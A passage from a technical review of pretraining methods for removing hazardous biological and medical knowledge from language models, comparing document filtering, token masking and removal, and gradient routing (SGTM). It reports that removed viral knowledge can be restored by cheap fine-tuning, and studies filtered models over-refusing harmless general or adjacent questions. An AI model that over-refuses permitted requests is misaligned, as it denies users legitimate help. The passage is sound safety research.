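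The widest filter resembles a classifier with high recall and low precision, since 82% of the sequences it removed were not labelled as viral. Yet the average loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.006. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised viral loss by 0.161, compared with 0.102 for the narrowest.

These results may be too optimistic for text, where hazardous and harmless material can appear in the same paragraph. Filtering also removed knowledge of viruses very unevenly. At 650 million parameters, filtering out all viruses raised the loss on influenza A proteins by only 0.008. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the damage to viral predictions was to those for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and that the unfiltered model predicted best. Losing little benign knowledge is less impressive if the filter barely affected predictions for some of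 the dangerous pathogens.

The removed knowledge was cheap to restore. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences brought it back to the unfiltered model's level on viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at an estimated cost of $47 to $79. That estimate excludes the cost of finding the sequences, but most of them are public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had already found quick recovery in Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. After less than one H100-hour of fine-tuning on related viruses, Evo 2 predicted sequences from a held-out species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data.

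In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter models, recovering the viral knowledge raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, more than filtering had. A trusted user who restores the knowledge this way may therefore end up with a model that is slightly worse on other proteins.

### Which studies scored adjacent knowledge?

All three studies measured some adjacent knowledge separately, but none covered it well. Chen and colleagues were the most direct, since they used their scores for harmless chemistry and biology to choose between filters.

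Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families and measured the loss on the others, which are one kind of adjacent knowledge. At 650 million parameters, that loss rose little. The largest increases were in families with few test sequences, where the estimates are least reliable.

The researchers did not separately score the 1.9 million non-viral proteins that the widest filter removed for resembling viral ones. These proteins make up about 4% of all non-viral sequences. If they make up a similar share of the test sample, a 0.1 rise in the loss on them would raise the non-viral average by only 0.004, which is within the range the researchers observed. The flat average is therefore compatible with substantially worse performance on the closest relatives of viral proteins.

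O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology. In the conference version of their paper, they plot both scores as bars without printing the values, and describe the effects on general performance as minor. But school biology is a lenient test of this filter, because most of the documents the filter removed from the annealing data were research papers, and a model can learn school biology from textbooks, encyclopedias and ordinary web pages.

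The two remaining MMLU subjects, virology and medical genetics, are in neither group because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Harmless questions in these fields count only towards the overall MMLU score, where even a large loss would barely show.

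## Does masking single tokens cost less than dropping documents?

Because a document filter keeps or drops each document whole, it loses some harmless sentences and lets some hazardous ones through. Rathi and Radford measured both errors in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the forget set. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all documents, 37% were more than 10% medical, so at least half of these must have passed the filter.

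Short passages can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose training documents were in English but occasionally contained a French phrase. Its developers could still get it to produce some basic French. A document-level filter would have had to discard a lot of English text to prevent this.

### How masking and removal work

Both kinds of token filtering start with a classifier that estimates, for every token in the training text, the probability that it belongs to the forget set. Tokens above a threshold get the label m = 1 and all others get m = 0. The ordinary loss on the token x at position i is

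ℓ_i = −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

and ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses. Token loss masking minimises

masked loss = Σ (1 − m_i) · ℓ_i

so a flagged token contributes nothing. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the masked loss this way and point out that every token has two roles in training. It is a target when the model predicts it, and it is context when the model predicts the tokens that follow. Masking takes away only the target role.

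Token removal takes away both. If x̃ is the same text with a placeholder in every flagged position, training minimises

removal loss = −Σ (1 − m_i) · log p(x_i | x̃_1, …, x̃_(i−1))

The next table shows how both methods handle the sentence "Next, insert the catheter and wait" when the classifier has flagged "insert the catheter". Each word counts as one token, and ■ is the placeholder.

| Word to predict | What the model has read, with masking | What the model has read, with removal | Does the loss count? |
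|---|---|---|---|
| insert | Next, | Next, | No |
| the | Next, insert | Next, ■ | No |
| catheter | Next, insert the | Next, ■ ■ | No |
| and | Next, insert the catheter | Next, ■ ■ ■ | Yes |
| wait | Next, insert the catheter and | Next, ■ ■ ■ and | Yes |

The methods differ in the last two rows. Masking keeps "catheter" in the model's input, so the model can still learn something about it from the text that follows. Removal leaves only a three-token gap in its place, so the model learns nothing about catheters from the sentence.

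Both methods also make the model less likely to write the flagged words. Cross-entropy training raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probability of every other token. If the classifier flags a word wherever it appears, the word is never a target, so training only lowers its probability.

### What a model learns from words it doesn't have to predict

For some purposes, learning from masked words is the whole point. Wang and colleagues, who masked toxic Reddit posts, call their method SLUNG, short for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". Its general form gives flagged tokens a loss of their own:

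loss = −Σ [ (1 − m_i) · log p_i + m_i · f_i ]

Here p_i is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at position i. Setting f_i to 0 gives token loss masking. Setting it to log(1 − p_i) gives "unlikelihood" training, which penalises the model for assigning a flagged token a high probability.

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on facts. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on statements about invented authors, with the authors' names flagged, and then asked it questions about those authors. Another language model graded the answers.

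| Training on the statements | Answers that name an author | Fully correct answers | Partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The masked model almost never used a name, writing "he" or "she" instead, but it still gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers as the model with ordinary training. This result is good for a developer worried about copyright but concerning for one worried about bioweapons. If a developer masked only a pathogen's name, the model could still learn the facts around it and answer questions that name the pathogen, so the mask has to cover the whole hazardous passage.

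In the toxicity experiment, unlikelihood training, which pushes harder against flagged words than masking does, left the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. Its perplexity on them was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked model, a difference of about 0.04 in loss. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences scored 17.2, so masking itself seems to have done no harm on this text. None of the methods made a measurable difference on the general text the model was originally trained on.

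Masking the loss on a token doesn't stop the model from reading it as context. Yuan and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training collection with wrong words that a small language model had picked to sound plausible, which made the trained models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss at exactly those positions didn't help. One model ended up slightly worse than without the mask and another about level. Keeping the loss but marking the wrong words in the input as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage, so a good part of the harm came from reading the wrong words. A hazardous fact isn't the same thing as a wrong word, but the model still reads it when its loss is masked.

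Even after removal, the model may still work out part of the missing subject from the rest of its training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games and masked every reply to a check. One of these models put about half of its probability on moves that left the king in check. But when there were at least two legal replies, the one it rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained on everything and 30% for chance.

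The masked model might have learned this by reading the replies as context. To rule that out, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from ordinary chess. The models trained without checks mainly lacked the rule that a player in check must get out of it.

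### Finding the medical tokens

Rathi and Radford defined medicine broadly to include symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology. They excluded public health, psychiatry and the parts of genetics and biochemistry with no medical use. They therefore intended the model to lose its knowledge of viruses, and hoped to preserve the biology outside this definition.

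Labelled documents are fairly easy to come by, but labelled tokens are not. The researchers got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text, such as references to health or to one particular drug. The labelling had four steps:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with poorly fitting descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
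2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average).
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.
4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens and ran it over the whole training collection, because running Gemma over everything would have cost far too much.

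The third step extends the labels to cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. This step probably matters a lot, given what SLUNG models learned about authors they couldn't name.

Rathi and Radford built the classifier on a pair of language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, so that it could use the context on both sides of a token. With 224 million parameters, it reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

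The researchers built the document classifier on the same pair of models, using document labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and it scored 0.941. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because classifying a document is a different task from labelling each of its words. But a poor classifier doesn't seem to be the reason document filtering did worse.

### Biology loss at equal medical loss

The main comparison uses the 521-million-parameter models described earlier, which Rathi and Radford trained on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. When token-filtered and document-filtered models had the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology papers. This is the most direct evidence available that token filtering loses less benign knowledge, because it compares fully trained models with the same amount of medical knowledge removed,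 across a wide range of filtering levels.

 

However, the paper shows the size of the gap only in a plot. The true advantage may be smaller, because medical loss makes models that were never trained to predict medical words look better than they are.

A chess experiment gives some independent support. Marosi and Antal removed most of the games containing a check, and separately masked replies to check until the same share of them remained. They then measured how much better at the rest of chess each model had to become before it could handle a check. By this measure, removing games delayed the skill 78–87% as much as masking did, so at equal ability in the rest of the game, the masked models were worse at handling checks. The comparison doesn't count any extra training a model may need to become that good at the rest of the game.

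Rathi and Radford tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models with questions, which avoids most of the problem with loss. All the filtered models scored around chance on Indian and American medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American questions and the medical part of MMLU, and about equally well on the retain subjects. Rathi and Radford used a single threshold for each method in this test, so the amount of medical knowledge removed wasn't matched. But a method that removes more medicine without losing more biology is better however the two are weighted.

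The evidence that token filtering loses no more benign knowledge than dropping documents is weak. The paper's text reports no noticeable drop on any retain subject, but a figure caption mentions a slight drop in biology for token filtering and none in other subjects. A multiple-choice test of a model this small could easily miss a moderate loss.

The models also answered commonly searched health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers three to four times less relevant and coherent. It also made them 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times according to a caption. Document filtering had a smaller effect. On general instructions with no medical content, all the models did about equally well. Performance dropped very slightly after filtering, but the researchers ran this test only once, so the drop could be chance.

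The models' answers to a question about how adults usually get botulism show the difference between the methods. The document-filtered model still linked botulism to contaminated food, though it named the wrong bacteria. The masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with token removal described it as a problem with cell division.

Masking tokens and removing documents did about equally well on the retain subjects, so neither clearly preserves more benign knowledge. Removal seems to be more thorough, since fine-tuning restored the masked model's medical knowledge with about a quarter as much text as the model trained without the documents needed. This is consistent with the masked model having learned something from context.

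### A comparison without matched removal

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a second set of results for the same subjects in *DETER*. Their paper is mainly about training a model against medical text during pretraining, but they also trained document-filtered and token-filtered models as baselines. They used FineWeb-Edu, a definition of medicine close to Rathi and Radford's, and the removal variant of token filtering.

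The table shows how much the paper's "task loss" rose compared with an unfiltered model. Task loss is the model's average loss on the words of the correct answer to a test question, when the question is given without answer options. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the rise for biology by the rise for medicine.

| Parameters | Method | General text loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | Biology ÷ medical |
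|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document filtering | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.35 |
| 113 million | Token removal | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 0.33 |
| 224 million | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.24 |
| 224 million | Token removal | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.29 |
| 521 million | Token removal | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 0.28 |
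| 1,030 million | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |
| 1,030 million | Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.33 |

Token removal damaged biology more than document removal did at every model size, but it also damaged medicine about twice as much. The ratio of biology damage to medicine damage was nearly the same for both methods. The greater damage to biology seems to count against the claim that token removal preserves more benign knowledge, but the similar ratios could mean that the methods are equally precise and token removal just has a stronger effect.

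The ratios can't establish that either. At 521 million parameters, we would need to know how much a document filter raises biology loss when it is strict enough to raise medical loss by 2.61. If the two rose in exact proportion, biology loss would rise by about 0.76, slightly more than the 0.72 for token removal. If biology loss rose more than proportionally, document filtering would be clearly worse, and if it rose much less, document filtering would be better. The table is consistent with all three possibilities because it has only one document-filtered model at each size.

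The loss of benign knowledge seems most likely to grow faster as the document filter gets stricter. The filter in this experiment already caught 99% of the medical documents in a test set, at a precision of 45%, so a stricter one would mostly have to remove documents about other subjects because they contain an occasional medical sentence. This is a guess, since Glarou and Jaggi didn't train models with stricter filters.

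The small differences between the ratios mean very little. The table's figures are averages over four checkpoints from late in training. If we use only the final checkpoint at 113 million parameters, both ratios round to 0.32, and the ratio for token removal is very slightly higher. The researchers pretrained each model once, and the biology test has only 454 questions.

The methods also removed different amounts of text in all but the largest model. The document filter dropped 20% of all tokens, while token removal hid 15%, or 20% in the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi chose the 15% rate to match the general loss of their own method, not to match document filtering.

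General loss rose slightly with token removal and fell slightly with document filtering. On a loss of 3, a rise of 0.03 is an increase of 1%, which is equivalent to losing about 18% of the training compute, using the earlier exponent of 0.05. The loss rose partly because every model trained for the same number of steps, and placeholders took up 15% or more of the token-filtered model's positions.

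Some of the rise may reflect worse prediction of medical words in the general test documents rather than collateral loss. The document filter would keep these documents, but they still contain some medical words. If 2% of their tokens were medical and the loss on those tokens rose by 1.5, that would add 0.03 to the average loss. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by removing medical tokens from their non-medical test texts.

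Something similar could affect the biology scores. The correct answer to a biology question may contain a word such as "antibody", which a medical classifier would often flag. A model that rarely had to predict that word in training would have a high loss on the answer, even if it could pick the answer from a list. This might be why biology scores dropped so clearly here but only slightly on the multiple-choice tests.

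### Recognising and refusing medical questions

A model can also lose usefulness by refusing harmless requests. Developers usually want a model to decline hazardous questions politely instead of making up an answer, but a model may not be able to do this for a subject it knows nothing about. Earlier research found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to handle toxicity properly.

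Rathi and Radford first checked whether filtered models could still recognise medical text. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate medical tokens from others. The classifier performed only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

The 1.8-billion-parameter models were then trained to refuse health questions in a single sentence while answering general instructions normally. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing notably more general instructions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the ordinary one. The document-filtered model refused general instructions almost as often as health questions.

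That is a large collateral loss that would not show up in test scores or text loss, but it depends partly on the form of the refusal. When the models refused with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general instructions. It refused health questions slightly less often than the ordinary and masked models did, while the model trained with token removal again refused them substantially more often.

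Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than identifying toxic passages. In a further test that supports this, small token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text but were much worse than the ordinary model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

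The explanation also suggests a risk to adjacent knowledge, since a harmless biology question may contain many of the same unfamiliar words. The refusal test couldn't detect this because its general instructions had little to do with medicine.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested how often models that kept hazardous knowledge refused adjacent questions. They put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during further pretraining. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Their 14-billion-parameter model refused 33 of 166 virology questions from MMLU, compared with 97 after refusal training without the hazardous answers.

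To test whether knowledge was responsible, they varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing virology ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This suggests that a model without the knowledge may refuse more of the closely related harmless questions. The finding is consistent with the results for token removal, because separating medicine from everyday requests is much easier than separating dangerous virology from harmless virology. The marker method's drawback is that it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and Lee and colleagues recommend it only where the provider keeps the parameters private.

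## How does routing work, and what did it cost when biology was routed out?

With gradient routing, the model trains on every article, hazardous or not, and the developer controls which parameters change in response. If the hazardous knowledge ends up in parameters that hold little else, deleting those parameters should remove little benign knowledge. The most detailed measurement of this loss comes from Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia.

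### The original method

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. The MLP contains hundreds or thousands of hidden units. One matrix of parameters, the up-projection, determines each unit's activation, which is how strongly it responds to the text. A second matrix, the down-projection, combines the activations into the MLP's output.

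In the backward pass, the training algorithm starts from the loss and works back through the blocks, calculating each gradient from the gradients of whatever comes later in the network. Cloud and colleagues attach a weight α to every connection along the way:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is any value the network computes, the sum runs over the values u that the network computes directly from v, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v does. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal on that connection, and the developer can choose different values of α for each document or token.

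In practice, the researchers set these weights only on the activations of a few layers. Their code replaces an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the model's predictions don't change. But when m is 0, no learning signal passes back through that activation to the parameters that produced it.

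To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues used this in a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. They add new hidden units to some of the layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in forget documents, they reduce the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes to below zero, which pushes those units away from predicting the tokens.
3. They delete the new units, then fine-tune the model very briefly on retain data to repair the damage from the deletion.

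One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. When some of those stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering did, but it also raised the loss on the other stories, roughly in proportion to the amount of data routed.

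Another of their experiments suggests why routing might harm adjacent knowledge. They trained a 303-million-parameter model while routing everything it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. This is an example of absorption, in which routed text creates features in the chosen part of the network that also help to predict related text. The rest of the network then has less error to correct.

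Absorption is useful when the classifier misses related text that is hazardous. But it could also draw in harmless text on a neighbouring subject, and deletion would then remove that knowledge too. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and argue only that routing could plausibly achieve a better trade-off. They also found that the results depended heavily on which data they routed, where they routed it and how strongly they masked the rest, which makes the trade-off hard to control.

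### SGTM step by step

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) divides every block of a model into a general part and a removable part before training starts. The Wikipedia model has 16 blocks, each with 32 attention heads and 4,096 hidden units. Shilov and colleagues reserved one head and 64 hidden units in each block for biology. Based on the dimensions they give, the removable part has about 4.2 million of the model's 254 million parameters, or 1.7%.

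The division runs through the middle of each matrix. For an input x, the MLP computes

hidden = σ(x · W₁ + b₁)

output = hidden · W₂ + b₂

where σ is a fixed non-linear function. The removable part consists of the 64 columns of W₁ that feed the reserved units, the matching 64 entries of b₁, and the 64 rows of W₂ that carry those units' activations to the output. For the reserved attention head, it consists of the parameters that compute the head's activations and the rows of the output matrix that carry them onwards. All the other parameters are general, including b₂ and the embeddings, which represent the words themselves.

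Training then treats three kinds of text differently. The shares in the table are for the Wikipedia experiment.

| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Forward pass | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget (biology) | 3.7% | Whole network | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | About 87% | Whole network | All |
| Retain | About 10% | Removable part set to zero | General only |

On forget text, the model predicts with its full network, and the training algorithm calculates every gradient but sets those of the general parameters to zero before updating the model. On retain text, the model predicts without the removable parameters, which trains the general parameters to work alone. After training, ablation permanently sets the removable parameters to zero, so the finished model runs as it did on retain text.

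Every article had a label, including those called "unlabelled", which were a random 90% of the non-biology articles. Shilov and colleagues trained on these in the ordinary way, which makes absorption possible. If an article about a hospital contains a paragraph on bacteria, that paragraph can update the removable part, which already specialises in biology. If the researchers had treated the article as retain text, the removable part would have been switched off, and only the general parameters could have learned about the bacteria. But articles on history and geography also update the removable part, and ablation deletes whatever it learned from them.

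**Masking parameter gradients disturbs training less than the original method does.** In the original method, blocking an activation also blocks the learning signal to earlier layers, which changes the gradients of parameters that should still be updated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that increasing a removable parameter in an early block would lower the loss by 0.3 through general units in later blocks and raise it by 0.1 through removable ones. The loss would fall by 0.2 overall, so training should increase the parameter. If the mask blocks the path through the general units, the gradient reflects only the rise of 0.1, so training decreases the parameter and makes the prediction worse.

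SGTM avoids this because it calculates all the gradients before discarding any. Each removable parameter gets the same gradient as in ordinary training, and the update leaves the general parameters unchanged.

The original method also isolates the forget set less well than SGTM. The gradient for a down-projection depends on the activations going into it and the gradient at its output, and a mask on the hidden units changes neither. Forget text can therefore still update the general units' rows of W₂ and every layer the developer chose not to mask. SGTM also blocks these updates.

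The usual training algorithm, AdamW, complicates routing because it adjusts parameters using running averages of past gradients, so a parameter can still move when its current gradient is zero. In GRAM, Roland and colleagues use a separate copy of the algorithm for each set of parameters, a practice they credit to Shilov and colleagues.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The training data was English Wikipedia, with 3.7 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic from the 64 in Wikipedia's own classifier. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

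The researchers compared a model trained with SGTM to an ordinary model and two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed everything labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment, because these articles are the most likely to contain biology. The researchers held back 5,000 articles per topic for testing. They counted medicine, chemistry and environment as knowledge adjacent to biology, and culture, geography, history and society as general knowledge.

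The next table gives the compute penalties. A penalty of 7% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 7% less compute.

| Test articles | Weak filter | SGTM | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (forget set) | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment (adjacent) | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society (general) | −10% | 5% | −15% |

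SGTM removed the most biology. The damage it did to adjacent knowledge was about midway between that of the two filters, and it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge.

The negative penalties come from the fixed number of training steps, which gave the filtered models more text on other subjects. But this explains only part of the weak filter's gain, which was equivalent to 10% more compute. Dropping 3.7% of the text allows about 4% more training on the rest, which should be worth roughly 4% more compute. The filtered model may also have benefited from not having to use any parameters for biology articles. The remaining six points could also be due to chance, because they correspond to a difference in loss of only about 0.3%, using the earlier exponent of 0.05.

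SGTM gets no such gain, because 3.7% of its training steps use biology articles that the general parameters never learn from. An ordinary model learns some grammar and general facts from those articles. This could explain much of SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge, and the rest may come from general knowledge that ended up in the removable part. If so, the penalty should be smaller when the forget set is smaller, which would fit Cloud and colleagues' finding that the penalty grew with the amount of data routed. Shilov and colleagues think a real hazardous subject would probably make up less than 4% of the training text.

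The paper gives this penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others. It also describes the penalty as the computation used by the masking operations, which seems to be a mistake. The researchers calculated the penalty from the finished model's loss, so it doesn't include any extra arithmetic needed for masking.

Even the weak filter made the model slightly worse at adjacent subjects, although it dropped no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment. The biology articles must have taught the ordinary model something about those subjects, and this helped more than the extra training on medicine and chemistry that the filtered model received.

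### Is SGTM's trade-off better?

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM has a better trade-off between retaining and forgetting than either filter. This holds for their training curves, where the SGTM run had a higher biology loss than the filtered runs at any given loss on general or adjacent articles. They found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead, with history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects.

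But those curves compare SGTM with filtered models partway through training. Of the finished models, the weakly filtered one has a 7% penalty on adjacent knowledge, compared with 38% for SGTM, and its penalty on biology is only four points lower. It is also better at general knowledge, so most developers would probably accept the slightly smaller penalty on biology.

The training curves matter most to a developer who needs the model to reach a certain standard and can pay for a longer run. Based on the penalties in the table, an SGTM model would need about 16% more compute to match the weakly filtered model on general knowledge, and about 50% more to match it on adjacent knowledge. This assumes that extra training helps an SGTM model as much as an ordinary one. The SGTM model would relearn some biology, but if the curves stayed in the same order, it would still know less biology than the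 filtered model. SGTM therefore looks better for a developer who wants the model to know as little biology as possible and has compute to spare.

A developer with a fixed budget should compare the finished models. If the weak filter removes enough biology, there is little reason to use SGTM, because the model would lose more of everything the developer wants to keep. If it doesn't, the developer has to choose between SGTM and the strict filter. SGTM removed more biology and did much less damage to adjacent subjects, but the strict filter scored 20 points higher on general knowledge. SGTM would presumably be the better choice for a medical assistant, and the strict filter for a tool for historians.

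The comparison depends largely on whether a four-point difference in biology penalty is small. Neither model would be much help to a biologist. With a 95% penalty, the weakly filtered model predicted biology articles a little worse than an ordinary model with 64 million parameters would, and with a 99% penalty, SGTM did worse than one with 34 million, the smallest that the researchers trained.

The difference is more noticeable when measured in loss. The table below shows the penalties as changes in loss, assuming an exponent of 0.05 for every subject. The true exponents vary, so the figures are only illustrative.

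| Test articles | Weak filter | SGTM | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +16% | +26% | +17% |
| Adjacent | +0.4% | +2.4% | +5.7% |
| General | −0.5% | +0.3% | −0.7% |

On this scale, SGTM raised biology loss about 1.6 times as much as the weak filter did, and the ratio is similar with an exponent of 0.10. So the weak filter's removal is only slightly less thorough than SGTM's when measured in compute, but considerably less thorough when measured in loss.

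The table also suggests that filtering may have difficulty removing as much biology knowledge as SGTM does. Replacing the weak filter with the strict one added 60 points to the adjacent penalty but only one point to the biology penalty. If that is typical, a filter strict enough to match SGTM on biology would remove far more adjacent knowledge than SGTM does. Filtering would then be better for moderate removal and SGTM for very thorough removal.

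However, the strict filter was a crude way to remove more biology, because it dropped every article on chemistry and the environment, even those with no biology in them. A filter that used the classifier's biology scores would drop an article on antibiotics before one on steelmaking. It would probably keep more adjacent knowledge while removing as much biology, but Shilov and colleagues didn't test one. They didn't test token filtering on this data either.

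It is also unclear how much of SGTM's extra biology loss comes from missing knowledge. In one fine-tuning test, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than that of a weakly filtered model with similar general ability, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that penalties of 95% and 96% could make filtering look practical enough. They reply that loss is only a proxy for ability, and that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because a 254-million-parameter model is too weak to test for dangerous skills. On the Wikipedia results alone, the weak filter seems the better default.

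### Other ways to route

Shilov and colleagues also tested four other forms of routing on the same Wikipedia data, each with one attention head and 64 hidden units reserved for biology. The variants differ mainly in how much of the network can still change during training on biology text.

| Variant | Treatment of biology text | Result compared with SGTM and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing | Blocks gradients at activations in some layers | Trade-off curve similar to the weak filter's, but far less progress along it for the same compute |
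| Activation masking | Switches off the general part in the forward pass | Trade-off curve similar to the weak filter's, with a smaller compute penalty than the original method |
| SGTM with shared projections | Also updates the output matrices of the MLPs and attention heads | Lower final retain loss than SGTM, but a worse trade-off than SGTM or either filter |
| SGTM with shared attention | Also updates all the attention heads and the MLPs' output matrices | Lower final retain loss than SGTM, but a worse trade-off than SGTM or either filter |

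The original method was by far the least efficient. Its fully trained model had about the same losses on biology and the retain set as the weakly filtered model had 20% of the way through training. This is strong evidence that blocking activations disrupts learning. In the bilingual story experiment, SGTM also had lower retain loss and higher forget loss than the original method at every level of labelling the researchers tried.

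On biology text, activation masking turns off everything in each block except one attention head and 64 hidden units. The model's predictions on that text are therefore bound to be poor, and the removable part has to learn basic English as well as biology. The down-projections can still leak, as in the original method.

The two shared variants let biology text update more of the network, so the finished model keeps more general and adjacent knowledge, but also more biology. Shilov and colleagues note that the version with shared attention closely resembles Memorization Sinks, an earlier method designed to isolate text a model has memorised.

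A still looser version reserved 256 hidden units per block and also let biology text update the embeddings. After ablation, its biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter. SGTM therefore removes biology better than filtering only when isolation is strict, and that strictness also causes its drawbacks.

### The argument over whether routing beats filtering

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nardo (2025) draws on Cloud and colleagues' experiments to argue for routing, mainly because it handles imperfect labels better. If a filter misses some dangerous text, the model has to store what it learns from that text in its general parameters. With routing, the removable part already contains much of the relevant knowledge, so storing a second copy elsewhere would do little to improve the model's predictions. Nardo adds that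 the removable part must be large enough to hold the knowledge, or the model will store the rest in its general parameters.

Routing also gives developers more control, according to the post. To cover every combination of four categories of dangerous knowledge, a developer would need to train 16 filtered models, but only one routed model with four removable parts. The developer could also switch off a part gradually and watch how the model's behaviour changes, which is impossible if the model never learned the subject.

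One commenter doubted that the knowledge would stay in the removable part of the model, because the learning signal passes through that part on its way to earlier layers, which might then learn the same material. The commenter estimated a roughly 63% chance that a routed model would still learn significantly more of the unwanted behaviour than a filtered one. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by stopping the general parameters in every layer from learning from it. Unlabelled text can still update the earlier layers, but the biology results suggest that this leak is small, at least on Wikipedia.

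Sanderson objected in a reply that routing reduces general performance, which the leading AI companies care a great deal about. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, routing did worse than filtering on the retain set. The difference was modest, but the model was also very small. For open-weight models, Sanderson thought that routing with partial labels was still well behind O'Brien and colleagues' filtering at resisting attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. More complete labels would probably close that gap, but filtering would then probably win on performance. On this view, the main benefit of routing is that it works with far fewer labels.

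The Wikipedia experiment mostly supports the objection. SGTM reduced the model's general knowledge while both filters improved it, and it affected adjacent knowledge much more than the weak filter did. But SGTM also removed more biology than either filter, even though every article had a topic label. A likely reason is that a label for a whole article doesn't identify a paragraph of biology inside an article on something else. So even when every document has a label, the labels may still miss a lot of text.

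Routing can reduce general performance less than it did here. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with children's stories that were all correctly labeled, GRAM's compute ratio on the stories outside the removable topics was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering. They regard filtering as the gold standard when every label is correct, but found that GRAM removed more than filtering when half of the labels were missing.

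## What has been measured for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics?

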